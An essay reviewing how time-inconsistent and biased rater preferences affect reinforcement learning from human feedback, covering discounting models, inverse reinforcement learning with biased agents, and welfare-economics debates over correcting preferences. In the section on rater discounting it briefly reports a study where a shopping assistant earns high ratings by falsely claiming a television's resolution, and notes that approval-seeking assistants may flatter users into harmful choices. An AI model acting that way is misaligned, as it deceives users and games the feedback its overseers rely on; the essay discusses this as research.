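# Correcting time-inconsistent and biased human preferences in learning from human feedback

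## How models learn from raters, and what makes a preference inconsistent over time

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of the systems' outputs. Developers use it for chat assistants because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can pick the better of two answers. They treat those choices as evidence of what people want, though what people want can depend on when they are asked. On Sunday a woman may want to spend Monday evening at the gym, but when Monday evening comes she may want to go home. Economists call preferences time-inconsistent when they change like this merely because time passes, and many psychologists count them among the systematic ways in which people depart from their own aims. Researchers disagree about whether developers should treat such patterns as errors to correct or as preferences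 to learn. That disagreement rests on an older dispute in philosophy about whether it is irrational to care less about one's own future, and whether natural selection's role in producing that attitude counts against it.

### From comparisons to a trained model

RLHF has three steps. First, raters, the people whose judgements train the model, each see a prompt with two responses and mark the one they prefer. Second, developers fit a reward model to these comparisons. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number for each response, and fitting adjusts it until chosen responses tend to score above rejected ones. Third, the assistant generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the assistant towards responses that score well. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*,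 divides the steps slightly differently. His first step is the earlier training that teaches a model to follow instructions, and his second combines the comparisons and the reward model. He also points out that RLHF is now only one part of what developers do after a model's initial training on text, alongside methods that reward answers a program can check.

In the last step, the reward model replaces the rater, which keeps the method affordable. Christiano, Leike and colleagues used this method to train simulated robots and Atari players in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Their contractors compared pairs of one- to two-second video clips and averaged three to five seconds per pair, so an experiment needed between thirty minutes and five hours of human time.

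To get from choices to numbers, developers need a behavioural model, an assumed rule that turns a person's preferences into choices. The standard rule is

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(beta × (r(A) − r(B)))

where r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two responses, and logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts any number into a probability. Beta is the rationality parameter: it says how reliably the rater picks the response she values more. With beta at 1, a response that is better by one unit wins 73% of the time, and a response better by three units wins 95%. With beta at 0 she might as well flip a coin, and as beta grows without limit she picks the better response every time. The plain version in common use, the Bradley–Terry model, amounts to setting beta to 1, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes.

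Under this rule, a rater picks the response she values less only through random error. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) state explicitly in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that a fixed beta treats every deviation as uniform noise, so it cannot represent a systematic bias. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), developers likewise treat disagreement between raters as noise around one fixed underlying preference. Christiano and colleagues added a second source of random error, a 10% chance that the rater answers arbitrarily.

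Collecting more comparisons averages out raters' random errors but not a bias they share. Suppose 70 of 100 raters choose response A over response B because of a shared bias, and most would have chosen B without it. On its own, this pair trains the reward model to score A above B for any positive beta, and a thousand more raters with the same bias would only entrench the wrong ranking. Choosing a different fixed beta changes only the size of the gap between the scores.

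Some evidence suggests that the simple rule works better than this implies. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that a beta fitted to people's feedback can approximate many known systematic biases, and that using the fitted value improves the inferred rewards, both in simulation and in a user study. Fitting beta is most useful where a bias makes choices less reliable, and probably less useful where it makes people reliably choose what they would rather not have chosen. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict all of this person's smoking correctly and still be wrong about what they value.

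### Discounting and reversals

A person discounts the future when a reward counts for less with her the later it comes. A discount function gives the weight of a reward t periods away. Three forms matter here:

- Exponential discounting uses the weight gamma^t, with gamma between 0 and 1. Each period of delay costs the same proportion: if gamma is 0.9, every further day takes off a tenth of what is left.
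- Hyperbolic discounting uses the weight 1/(1 + kt), with k above 0. The first periods cost proportionally most. If k is 1 and periods are days, the first day of delay halves a reward's value, while the thirty-first takes off about 3% of what remains.
- Quasi-hyperbolic or beta-delta discounting, which economists associate with David Laibson, gives an immediate reward its full weight and any later reward the weight beta × delta^t, with beta below 1. Everything that is not immediate takes one extra cut, and after that the discounting is exponential.

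The beta in the last formula is a present-bias factor, which measures how much less a reward matters when it is not immediate. It is unrelated to the rationality parameter, which a different field also calls beta. Someone with a present-bias factor of 0.5 and a rationality parameter close to infinity halves the value of everything that is not immediate and acts on the result without error.

Reinforcement learning normally uses exponential discounting, partly because it comes with mathematical guarantees, but human choices seem to fit a hyperbolic curve better. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) cites many behavioural studies with this result. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) cites similar findings for monkeys, rats and pigeons, and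 adds that researchers still argue over how accurate the hyperbolic model is.

Evans and colleagues show the consequence with small sums of money, each weighted by 1/(1 + d), where d is the delay in days. A person offered 100 dollars now or 110 tomorrow takes the 100, because the 110 is worth only 110/2 = 55 to her now. If both payments come 30 days later, the sums and the gap between them stay the same, but she prefers to wait the extra day. The 100 dollars are then worth 100/31, about 3.23, and the 110 dollars are worth 110/32, about 3.44. She prefers the 110 until nine days before the first payment, when both are worth 10 to her, and after that she prefers the 100.

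Real people who choose like this may have other reasons. Fedus and colleagues give a similar example, in which a stranger offers a million dollars today or 1.1 million tomorrow. They explain that someone may take the million today because the stranger may not come back. If he has already kept his word for 365 days, waiting one more day adds little risk. So a reversal in someone's choices does not prove that she cares less about rewards just because they come later.

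The economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that only exponential discounting rules out preference reversals. His result covers discount functions that count delay from the present moment, which Fedus and colleagues call "sliding". Let x be the sooner sum and y the larger one that arrives a period later. A person waits for y when the weight of the later date, divided by the weight of the sooner one, exceeds x/y. Exponential discounting, gamma^t, keeps this ratio of weights the same at every distance, so the passing of time never changes her choice. If the ratio differs between two distances, she will reverse for any sums whose x/y lies between the two ratios. In the dollar case the ratio is 1/2 today and 31/32 a month out, and 100/110, about 0.91, lies between them. A quasi-hyperbolic discounter also reverses, but only when the sooner reward becomes immediate.

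Skalse and Abate give a planning example in which an agent can buy a gym membership (reward −1) or go home (0). If she buys the membership, she can exercise (−16) or go home (0), and if she exercises, she then enjoys the benefits (30). Each action takes one step, and a reward t steps away has weight 1/(1 + t).

| Course of action | Value at the start | Value once she has bought the membership |
| --- | --- | --- |
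| Buy, exercise, enjoy | −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = +1 | −16 + 30/2 = −1 |
| Buy, then go home | −1 | 0 |
| Go home at once | 0 | no longer open |

At the start, the full plan is her best option, but once she owns the membership, going home is better. Her preference changes because the effort and the benefit are both one step closer, which moves the value of the effort from −8 to −16 but the value of the benefit only from 10 to 15. The fee does not explain the change, since she pays it whether or not she exercises. An exponential discounter with gamma at 0.9 would carry out the plan, because she would value it at 8.9 at the start and the rest of it at 11 once inside the gym.

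A hyperbolic discounter's behavior depends on whether she foresees that her preferences will change and whether she can commit to a plan. A naive agent assumes that she will stick to her plan. She buys the gym membership, finds that she no longer wants to exercise, and goes home, an outcome worth −1 by her initial preferences. A sophisticated agent foresees the change, so she never buys a membership and gets 0. An agent able to commit, whom Skalse and Abate call resolute, acts on her initial preferences. She buys the membership, exercises and gets +1. Skalse and Abate prove that all three agents behave alike under exponential discounting.

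She could commit to exercising without relying on willpower. Suppose she could sign a contract at the start under which she immediately loses 2 if she leaves without exercising. Exercising, at −1, would then be better than leaving, at −2. She would never incur the penalty, so the plan would still be worth +1 to her, and a sophisticated agent would sign. Laibson made the general point in a 1997 article, quoted in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), that hyperbolic discounting gives people a motive to constrain their own future choices. In Evans and colleagues' main example, the sophisticated agent does this by taking a longer route to a vegetarian café to avoid passing a doughnut shop.

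### How a rater's discounting could enter the training data

Time-inconsistent preferences enter the data most directly when raters compare outcomes that arrive at different times. Users ask assistants whether to spend a bonus or save it, or whether to start revising tonight. A rater who sees one response in favour of 100 dollars now and another in favour of 110 tomorrow may choose according to her own discount function, and she may choose the other way when both dates are a month off. Because the prompts differ, the reward model can fit both labels, and nothing in the dataset shows a conflict. The assistant would learn to recommend waiting when both rewards are distant and taking the smaller one when it is immediate. Christiano and colleagues wrote in a footnote that they added up the predicted rewards within each clip without discounting. They said this could be read as treating the rater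 as indifferent to when things happen, and they thought it would be equally reasonable to infer her discount function. The choice hardly matters for two-second clips, but it might for advice about a pension.

Raters also give approval before anyone knows the consequences. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) study shopping assistants whose customers rate the conversation when it ends, before they find out whether the product does what they need. An assistant can earn a high rating by claiming that a television has a resolution it lacks. The customer mispredicts the outcome, as even a perfectly patient customer would. Discounting can add to the error, because a customer who does foresee some later disappointment may give it little weight. To correct the ratings, Liang and colleagues show evaluators a simulated outcome before they rate. They formally define what the customer really wants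 as a sum of rewards with exponential discounting, which assumes that the customer's preferences do not reverse over time.

A rater may also prefer advice that pleases her now and harms her later, even when she predicts its effects correctly. Being told she has earned a rest is pleasant immediately, while the harm from following that advice builds up over months. If she discounts hyperbolically, she gives the pleasure its full weight when she rates the response but discounts the later harm. Horter and colleagues write that annotators often reason myopically and neglect cumulative effects, and they specifically mention hyperbolic discounting. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists myopia among the documented biases that could influence raters' judgements. These are reasons to expect an effect, but whether it appears in trained models is an empirical question.

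Present bias is probably stronger in feedback that companies collect from their users than in ratings from paid workers, because users rate advice that they themselves would have to follow. A user who clicks a thumbs-up on advice about her own gym membership has to decide whether to exercise, while a paid rater judging the same advice for a stranger does not. Lambert reports that professional workforces produce the data for the most popular models, and he considers it an open question whether these workers follow the preferences in their instructions or their own.

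Suppose the woman with the gym plan gives feedback twice. Before buying the membership, she prefers a response that encourages the whole plan to one that tells her not to bother. The next evening, after buying it, she prefers a response that tells her it's fine to go home to one that urges her to exercise. Her preferences can change this way even if her rationality parameter is infinite and she judges correctly how hard the exercise is and how much good it will do her. More data won't settle which preference an assistant should learn to serve, because each label correctly records what she preferred when she gave it. An assistant that aims for her approval in the moment will encourage her to buy the membership and then to skip the exercise, which she originally considered the worst of the three outcomes. An assistant that holds her to the plan will work against what she wants when she asks.

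## The case for treating the biases as errors to correct

One response to the gym-goer's conflict is to side with her plan. On this view, she wants to get fit the whole time, and going home on Monday evening is a lapse. The smoker described by Evans and colleagues is a clearer case, because he both wishes to quit and regrets smoking. If developers mistake his habit for what he wants, their system may remind him to buy cigarettes before the shop shuts.

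Developers who use RLHF already treat raters' random slips as mistakes, and people who favour correction want to treat systematic errors the same way. Leaving those errors in the data amounts to assuming that people have no systematic faults. Evans and colleagues list several they think people have, including persistent false beliefs, poor planning, framing effects and time inconsistency.

### Acting against one's own preferences

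The computer scientist Stuart Russell has made the best-known version of this argument. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he proposes machines whose only objective is to realise human preferences. These machines start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from human behaviour. He restates these three principles in a later essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. If behaviour is the ultimate source of information about preferences, a machine that misinterprets it has nothing more basic to check its conclusions against.

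Russell illustrates the danger with Lee Sedol, the Go champion who lost to the program AlphaGo in 2016. Lee played at least one move that guaranteed his defeat, and AlphaGo could sometimes detect this. He wanted to win but couldn't calculate the right move. To infer this, and not that he wanted to lose, a machine must know something about how people choose moves. Russell describes the general task as reverse-engineering behaviour to find the underlying preferences, to the extent that they exist. People do this for one another by using their own minds as simulators. Machines can't, so he suggests studying the main ways people depart from rationality and working out how to learn preferences from behaviour that shows each one.

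In Russell's second example, Harriet, angry and frustrated, slaps a ten-year-old and may regret it immediately. Russell thinks a machine should usually attribute the slap to anger and poor self-control rather than to a taste for cruelty. If Harriet is furious about unfinished homework, her anger is also evidence that she wants the child to do well at school. So a machine that corrects for a bias can still learn from the biased behaviour, and a good model of the bias can help it learn more.

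Neither example quite matches time inconsistency. Lee would presumably accept at once that his move was a mistake, because it failed by the standard he was applying when he made it. But the gym-goer on Monday evening hasn't miscalculated, because going home is better given how she weighs things at that moment.

Russell comes closer to her situation with a woman who says she wants her preferences to change so that she wants cake less. He replies that she already prefers a future with less cake. He says she really wants a change in her cognitive architecture, the machinery that turns preferences into behaviour, so that her behaviour follows that preference more closely. This is the corrective view's central claim about temptation. It treats the craving as part of the machinery, which can be faulty, rather than as a competing preference. But the example is also consistent with her having two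 preferences, of which the one for cake usually wins.

### Putting the bias inside the inference

Evans and colleagues turned the idea into an algorithm. Their method is a form of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which means inferring what an agent wants from how it acts, given an assumption about how wants produce actions. Most IRL assumes that people choose the best plan apart from random error. Evans and colleagues kept the random error but put hyperbolic discounting inside the choice rule:

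P(a) is proportional to exp(beta × EU(a, s, d))

EU(a, s, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + k × d) + the expected value of EU(a′, s′, d + 1)

Here a is an action, s is the situation, and U is the undiscounted utility of taking a in s. The delay d is how far ahead the agent is looking, and k is how steeply she discounts. The last term adds the value of what she expects to do next, with the delay one step longer. Beta is the rationality parameter from RLHF. The first line is a softmax rule, and with only two options it reduces to the logistic rule that reward models use.

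Naive and sophisticated agents differ only in how they predict the next action, a′. A naive agent uses the delay d + 1, while a sophisticated agent resets the delay to zero, the value her future self will use when choosing.

To illustrate the rule with made-up numbers, suppose k is 1. A doughnut brings 6 on arrival and −4 one step later, while a meal at the vegetarian café brings nothing on arrival and 6 one step later. The doughnut shop is four steps away, and the café is two steps farther along the same road.

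| Where she is | Value of the doughnut | Value of the café |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 6/5 − 4/6 = 0.53 | 6/8 = 0.75 |
| At the doughnut shop's door | 6 − 4/2 = 4 | 6/4 = 1.5 |
| Anywhere, without discounting | 6 − 4 = 2 | 6 |

A naive agent, whom Evans and colleagues call Alice, sets out for the café and ends up in the doughnut shop. Beth, a sophisticated agent with the same tastes, foresees that she would do the same. If an eight-step detour avoids the shop, she takes it, because the café is still worth 6/10 = 0.6 to her at the start, more than the 0.53 she would get from the doughnut.

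To infer preferences, Evans and colleagues run this reasoning in reverse. They define a possible agent by five things: her utilities for the restaurants, her beliefs about which are open, her discount rate k, her beta and her type (no discounting, naive or sophisticated). They start by spreading probability evenly over a bounded range for each. For every combination on a grid, they multiply its starting probability by the probability that such an agent would take the observed walk, then rescale the results to add up to one. This is ordinary Bayesian updating on all five unknowns at once, so evidence about one changes the estimates of the others.

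Alice's walk shows why the joint inference helps. In the original example, another branch of the same doughnut shop is slightly closer to her starting point, so her route is inefficient whichever food she prefers. The two main explanations are that her choices are very noisy or that she is naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than a doughnut, because she set out towards it, but not by enough to walk past the shop. Beth's detour is also ambiguous. She may be avoiding temptation or, if a noodle shop on her route has closed, she may have gone there first without knowing. The model assigns a probability to each explanation.

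In their most striking example, the agent eats at the doughnut shop in two episodes and takes Beth's detour to eat at the café in one. Although she eats at the doughnut shop more often, the model gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café, because someone who simply preferred doughnuts would have no reason to take a longer route to avoid them. A version of the model without time inconsistency infers that she prefers doughnuts and treats the detour as noise, which makes its predictions of what she will do next uncertain.

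A probability of 0.59 is odds of about three to two, even though the evidence was designed to show the effect. The figure also depends on the starting assumptions, and it rises as Evans and colleagues make high noise less likely in them. I take it as a demonstration that the most frequent choice need not be the most valued one, but not as strong evidence that even this agent prefers the café.

In slides for a talk about the work, Evans and colleagues give an example of procrastination where the correction is even more cautious. Someone promises to comment on a friend's paper, which is due in eight days, and then does nothing for the remaining seven. Commenting would take one tedious day, and earlier comments help more. A model that assumes optimal planning infers that the person cares little about helping. A model that allows for discounting infers that they care somewhat more, because procrastination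 could explain the delay, but the value it assigns to helping is still low.

RLHF could in principle use the same approach by replacing the standard behavioural model with one that includes discounting. Testing would be needed to determine whether this would remove a bias from real rater data.

### What onlookers make of the same choices

The agents that Evans and colleagues studied were drawings on a grid, so there was no independent record of what they wanted. The researchers tested the model against people's judgements of the agents' preferences, assuming that people are good at inferring one another's preferences in simple, familiar settings.

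In the first experiment, 120 people in two groups saw either Alice's walk or Beth's. They had seen two earlier episodes suggesting that the agent preferred the café, and they knew she had accurate information. They then rated the plausibility of four explanations from a pilot study in which people wrote their own. Participants rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice and avoiding temptation highest for Beth, above alternatives such as wanting variety or a long walk. But the earlier episodes had already led people to believe that the agent preferred the café, which made temptation the natural explanation for choosing a doughnut.

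In the second experiment, participants saw no earlier episodes, the agent might be misinformed, and participants wrote explanations in their own words, 31 for Alice and 40 for Beth. This time, false beliefs and plain preferences ranked above temptation. For example, the agent might not have known about the nearer doughnut shop, or might have liked the further one better. The three highest-scoring explanations in each case were the same for the model and for people. Temptation scored lower in the model because it fits these walks only for a narrow range of utilities.

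In the third experiment, which used the three-episode example, 27 of the 50 participants (54%) inferred that the agent preferred the café. Evans and colleagues call this a majority, but their 95% interval of plus or minus 7 percentage points includes an even split, and the usual formula for 50 independent answers gives a margin of about 14 points. They also report little support for the idea that people infer that an agent most values what it chooses most often. That seems too strong, since nearly half of the participants reached the conclusion that counting meals would give.

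Together, the experiments suggest that many people explain some behaviour by temptation, especially when they already have reason to think that the person wanted something else, and that a model with hyperbolic discounting can reproduce much of this pattern. This is evidence against IRL methods that treat every departure from the best plan as noise. But agreement between the model and onlookers shows only that the model matches how people explain behaviour, and both could be wrong about the agent in the same way. A friend who sees the smoker light up may say that he gave in, when in fact he changed his mind about quitting last week. Evans and colleagues recognise this problem, and one of their priorities for further work is to find a standard for judging such algorithms other than human inferences about preferences.

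### A planning self and an impulsive self

Simulation offers another kind of test, because the researcher decides what the agent wants and can check whether an algorithm recovers it. Peysakhovich (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, does this with a different account of temptation. In his model, two systems share control of a person's choices. System 1 is fast and automatic, while system 2 is slow and deliberate. System 2 makes the final choice, but it pays a cost for overruling system 1, in proportion to how much system 1 loses:

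value of a = r2(a) − psi × (r1(a*) − r1(a))

Here r1 and r2 are the rewards of systems 1 and 2, a* is the option with the highest r1, and psi measures how difficult self-control is.

In his example, a dieter chooses between a doughnut and a kale smoothie. System 1 values the doughnut at 1 and the kale at 0, while system 2 values them at −1 and 1. Choosing the doughnut takes no self-control, so its overall value is system 2's −1. Choosing the kale is worth 1 − psi overall, so the dieter picks it if psi is below 2.

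If she orders today for tomorrow, both systems discount the snack, and system 1 discounts it more. Peysakhovich's simulations use discount factors of 0.6 for system 1 and 0.99 for system 2, which raise the threshold to 2 × 0.99/0.6 = 3.3. Someone whose psi is 3 will therefore eat a doughnut now and order kale for tomorrow. Each system discounts exponentially and would be consistent on its own, so the reversal comes from the way they share control.

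Peysakhovich then put such agents on a grid with a doughnut and a kale smoothie, and set psi at 5. Agents starting from the corner walked around the doughnut to reach the smoothie, while those starting close to the doughnut ate it. He generated 50 noisy walks for each version of the agent and gave the inference algorithms the true discount rates, so neither a shortage of data nor a wrong discount rate could explain a failure. Standard IRL still inferred that the agents liked doughnuts, because it could only explain the agents who ate them by assigning doughnuts a positive reward. An assistant relying on that result would bring the dieter a doughnut if the only alternative were to bring her nothing. Algorithms that used the correct two-system model learned that only system 1 liked the doughnut.

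The correction worked only when the model of the bias was close enough to the truth. Peysakhovich ran one version in which system 1 foresees that system 2 will overrule it later, and another in which it doesn't. An algorithm that assumed no foresight, applied to agents that had it, went wrong just as standard IRL did. The opposite mistake did less harm, since the algorithm still ranked the options correctly. This is a serious limitation for correcting real people's choices, because Peysakhovich knew which version had produced each dataset but calls it an open question which one describes people.

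If the model is right, an assistant can also use it to decide how to help. Adding kale to a lunch menu that already includes a doughnut does nothing for a dieter with psi at 5, because she will eat the doughnut anyway. Taking the doughnut off the menu would help her more, by system 2's standard, because she could then eat the kale without using self-control.

### Which self's utility counts

The phrase "by system 2's standard" points to the main difficulty within the corrective view, because anyone who corrects a lapse has to decide which of a person's conflicting wants is the aim and which is the lapse. Evans and colleagues decide this when they write down the model, by treating the undiscounted utilities as the agent's preferences and k as a bias. They can then estimate the strength of each from the data, but watching the agent walk to a café could not show that the discounting belonged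 among the preferences. Mindermann and Armstrong argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot resolve the general problem, even with a preference for simple explanations.

Peysakhovich openly takes the same step. If one assumes that system 2's utility is a person's true utility, his model gives a single verdict on whether an intervention helps her, which he counts as an advantage. He points out that hyperbolic models require a choice among the selves at different times, whereas the two systems persist throughout. But system 1 persists just as long as system 2, so treating its utility as the true one would give equally consistent verdicts, and these would favour eating doughnuts.

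System 2 is also less obviously the right choice outside dieting. Peysakhovich hopes to extend the model to cooperation, where he cites research suggesting that system 1 learns social habits and system 2 maximises reward. If system 2 is always the real self, someone who shares money on impulse but would have kept it after calculating has made an error, and an assistant should help her share less. Few people who favour correction would accept that. They could answer that the true utility belongs to whichever system the person identifies with in each area of life, but then dividing the mind into systems is not enough to show which utility is the true one.

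Russell discusses a different kind of conflict, which he takes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. People held a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds in one trial, and in another for the same 60 seconds plus 30 more in water one degree warmer. Most preferred to repeat the longer trial, although it contained all the pain of the shorter one plus more. Kahneman attributed this to the remembering self, which makes decisions based on the worst and last moments and largely ignores duration. He called the choice a mistake, but he also wrote that a theory of well-being can't ignore what people want.

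Russell is reluctant to make the sum of moment-by-moment rewards the standard. Someone choosing between five moments worth 10 each and one moment worth 40 among four worth nothing may prefer the second, although its total is lower. He notes that adding up rewards began as a mathematical convenience. His point also applies to the model of the doughnut-eater, whose supposed true preference is such a sum.

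One reply from holders of the corrective view is that people take sides in these conflicts themselves. Peysakhovich mentions people who pay a personal trainer to get them out of bed at six, which they would have no reason to do if they could simply carry out their plans. Beth takes extra steps to make her detour. Such choices are behavioural evidence that a person regards her coming preference as something to guard against. They are not quite decisive, since the later self might pay to undo the arrangement. In the legend that Russell retells, Ulysses has his sailors tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens safely, and he tells them in advance to ignore him when he begs for release. The sailors know which Ulysses to obey because the song bewitches him, but the gym-goer who wants to stay in bed is not bewitched.

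I think the shape of the hyperbolic curve provides a stronger reply. In the restaurant example, the agent values the doughnut and the café equally when she is two steps from the shop's door. From any greater distance she prefers the café, as she would without discounting. This holds generally for the weight 1/(1 + kt), because the weights of two dates become nearly equal as both move further away, so rankings made from far enough away match the undiscounted ones. The correction therefore restores the ranking she already holds whenever temptation is not close, which is a less arbitrary standard than the preference of an ideal self she has never been.

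This reply supports correcting only preference reversals. A quasi-hyperbolic discounter still discounts exponentially when all the outcomes are far away, so removing all of her discounting would go further than any view she holds. An exponential discounter never reverses her preferences, so the reply gives no reason to correct her. Correcting impatience itself would require a separate argument that impatience is irrational.

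Russell leaves unsettled which preferences should prevail when a person's preferences change, and he is wary of steering people. Nudges, which arrange choices so that people choose "better", assume a particular idea of a better life, and he thinks this goes against the principle that people's own preferences should decide. He would rather have tools that show people the long-term consequences of a decision and leave the decision to them. On Monday evening, such an assistant would tell the gym-goer how skipping exercise is likely to affect her by the spring. That would help if she had forgotten or misjudged the effects. If she knows them and still prefers to go home, her developers have to decide whether to train on that preference. Critics of the corrective view deny that she has an inner rational self whose judgment could show the developers that the preference was a mistake.

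## The case for learning the preferences as they stand

Governments that wanted to help people save more or eat better faced the question of whether people have an inner rational self before AI developers did, and economists have debated it. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue against treating a person's inconsistent choices as mistakes, working out what she would have chosen without those mistakes, and using the result to measure her welfare. They call this practice preference purification, a term from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. Evans and colleagues do something similar when they separate a walker's discounting from her tastes, and so does Peysakhovich when he attributes a dieter's love of doughnuts to system 1.

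Two other arguments for leaving people's preferences alone are independent of this criticism. Some apparent biases may be sensible responses to risk, and overriding what people say they want may be disrespectful even when they are wrong.

### Whether there is anything behind the bias

In one experiment that Infante and colleagues discuss, students who chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Other students received the mug first and then named a selling price, and their median was $7.12. Both groups would leave with either a mug or some money. The usual explanation is loss aversion, meaning that people weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. Being told that the mug is yours is a poor reason to value it twice as highly, so the figures seem inconsistent. But loss aversion does not show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

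In another experiment, workers chose a free snack that would arrive a week later. They picked unhealthy snacks more often when they chose in the late afternoon, when most were hungrier, than when they chose just after lunch, whatever time of day the snack was due. Someone's hunger today is a poor guide to what she should eat in a week, but we still can't conclude from this whether she should eat an apple or a Mars bar.

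Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who popularized "nudges", judge people's welfare by the choices they would make with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues test this standard on an imaginary man called Joe, who takes whichever of cake or fruit the cafeteria displays at the front of the counter. They give Joe all four advantages and call the result SuperReasoner. He knows exactly how fruit would affect his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but that information need not determine how he should weigh health against enjoyment. If his reasons leave the question open, he makes no error by following whichever inclination the display gives him. If rationality required him to rank every pair of options, he would have to invent a ranking, and it would be odd to claim that Joe had held it all along.

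The gym-goer's case differs because of the fourth advantage, complete self-control. With only the other three, she might understand everything about exercise and still go home. She would presumably exercise if she also had complete self-control, but that assumes self-control means sticking to Sunday's resolution, which is the point in dispute.

Infante and colleagues also doubt that system 2, the slow and deliberate part of the mind, could be the inner rational agent. System 1 evolved earlier, and system 2 seems to help mainly when system 1 runs into difficulty. So there is no obvious reason to expect system 2 to have its own complete and consistent preferences, as Peysakhovich's model assumes it does.

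They do allow exceptions. They accept that someone who pays the more expensive of two tariffs for identical electricity has made a mistake, because the cheaper tariff is better whatever she thinks of it. They also accept that a two-system model may be reasonable for a drug user who repeatedly tries and fails to quit, or for a former user who avoids reminders of the drug. This second exception probably covers the smoker who wishes to quit and the walker who detours around the doughnut shop. The critique is therefore stronger against correcting framing effects, or impatience in general, than against correcting a preference reversal that the person is already fighting.

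### How welfare economists reply

In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, Sugden paraphrases Sunstein as replying that people are so obviously making errors, and the effects on their welfare are so clear, that nobody needs a definition of error or welfare. That may be enough for a government considering one policy about one kind of mistake. Developers need something more general, because any correction they apply will affect millions of labels that nobody has examined individually.

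Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel offer a more careful method. They set aside only choices in which a person misunderstood her options, and they leave the ranking open where the remaining choices conflict. In Bernheim's example, Norma has heard that a yellow box contains pears and a red box contains apples. She misremembers and takes the yellow box, expecting bananas, but she would have taken the red one if she had looked inside. The method ranks the red box as better for her, and Sugden does not dispute this.

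Sugden does object to a harder application, in which Bernheim and two co-researchers asked people to value the same investment described once by its final payout and once by its interest rate. When people who misunderstood compound interest gave two different values, the researchers treated the one based on the payout as correct. Sugden replies that payout and interest rate are like two languages for describing the same cash flow, and that neither is the correct one. He also doubts that people without financial training reason by working out the cash flow and then discounting it. Bernheim's side seems stronger on this example, because people can spend a payout but not an interest rate.

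This method would support some corrections to rater data. If a customer praises a shopping assistant because she wrongly believes that a television has a high resolution, developers can discount her praise. But the method gives them no reason to discard either of the gym-goer's preferences, since she misunderstands nothing on Sunday or on Monday. Developers who followed the most careful version of behavioural welfare economics would keep both preferences and not rank them. Many economists who study present bias go further and judge welfare with the present-bias factor set to 1, which favours her Sunday preference.

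In *On the possibility of an anti-paternalist behavioural welfare economics*, Johanna Thoma (2021) argues that Bernheim and Rangel's approach withstands the criticism if economists rethink what a hidden preference is. According to Sugden, she means the preference a person would reach by reasoning well from their current interests, without changing the fundamental ones. Sugden replies that people's sense of what matters to them may change with circumstances as much as their choices do. The gym-goer's current interests, for example, favour exercise on Sunday and rest on Monday.

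*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by appealing to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes are consistent, not how she reasons. On this view, a purified preference doesn't require an inner agent who holds it. This answers the objection that purification relies on bad psychology, but consistency alone doesn't determine which attitude should change. The gym-goer could become consistent by exercising on Monday or by never planning to exercise.

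In *'On the Econ within'*, their reply to Hausman, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledge that he does not fully endorse the approach they criticise. Their original article also leaves room for a more modest kind of correction, which they call regularisation. A statistician mapping unemployment may have to assign a single home to someone with two addresses, but she need not claim that it is the person's true home. A reward model likewise gives each response a single score, even if raters have no single ranking. Developers could adopt Sunday's ranking because they need a consistent one, but they could not then claim that it is what the gym-goer really wanted.

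### Discounting as a response to risk

A hyperbolic discounter may value a late reward less because she thinks it is less likely to arrive, as in the example of the stranger who offers a million dollars. Uncertainty about the risk that it won't arrive can produce exactly the hyperbolic curve. The arguments so far assume instead that she values the reward less because of the delay itself.

Suppose that a promised reward may vanish before she receives it, and that the risk per day, lambda, is constant. The chance that the reward survives to day t is e^(−lambda × t), so if she knew lambda she would discount exponentially. Now suppose that she doesn't know it, and that her beliefs about it follow an exponential distribution with mean k. This distribution gives each possible rate the density (1/k) × e^(−lambda/k). To find the overall chance of survival, she averages over all the rates from zero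 upwards:

∫ e^(−lambda × t) × (1/k) × e^(−lambda/k) d(lambda) = (1/k)/(t + 1/k) = 1/(1 + kt)

Peter Sozou published this argument in 1998, and *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022) gives a more general version. The discount curve flattens because a high risk causes most of its losses early. A reward that has lasted a month therefore probably faces a low risk, so one more day adds little danger.

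Someone who discounts for this reason might have no impatience and just be maximising the money she expects to receive. If an algorithm treated her k as a bias and removed it, it would advise her as though every promise were certain to be kept.

But the argument doesn't justify her changing her mind as the dates approach. Suppose k = 1 and, as in the earlier example, she starts out preferring 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 dollars in 30. If both offers still stand after 30 days, that is evidence that the risk is low. By Bayes' rule, her beliefs about the risk still follow an exponential distribution, but its mean has fallen from k to k/(1 + 30k), which is 1/31. The 110 dollars due tomorrow are now worth 110/(1 + 1/31), about 106.6, so she waits. A time-inconsistent discounter would apply k = 1 again and take the 100.

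Surviving for 30 days multiplies the value of both payments by 31, so it can't change which is worth more. She could sensibly change her mind if she learned something unexpected, such as that the payer had lost his job, but not just because 30 days had passed. Uncertain risk makes her more patient with experience. At the start she would have refused to wait a day for an extra 10 dollars, but a month later she is willing to. The gym-goer, by contrast, becomes less patient over time.

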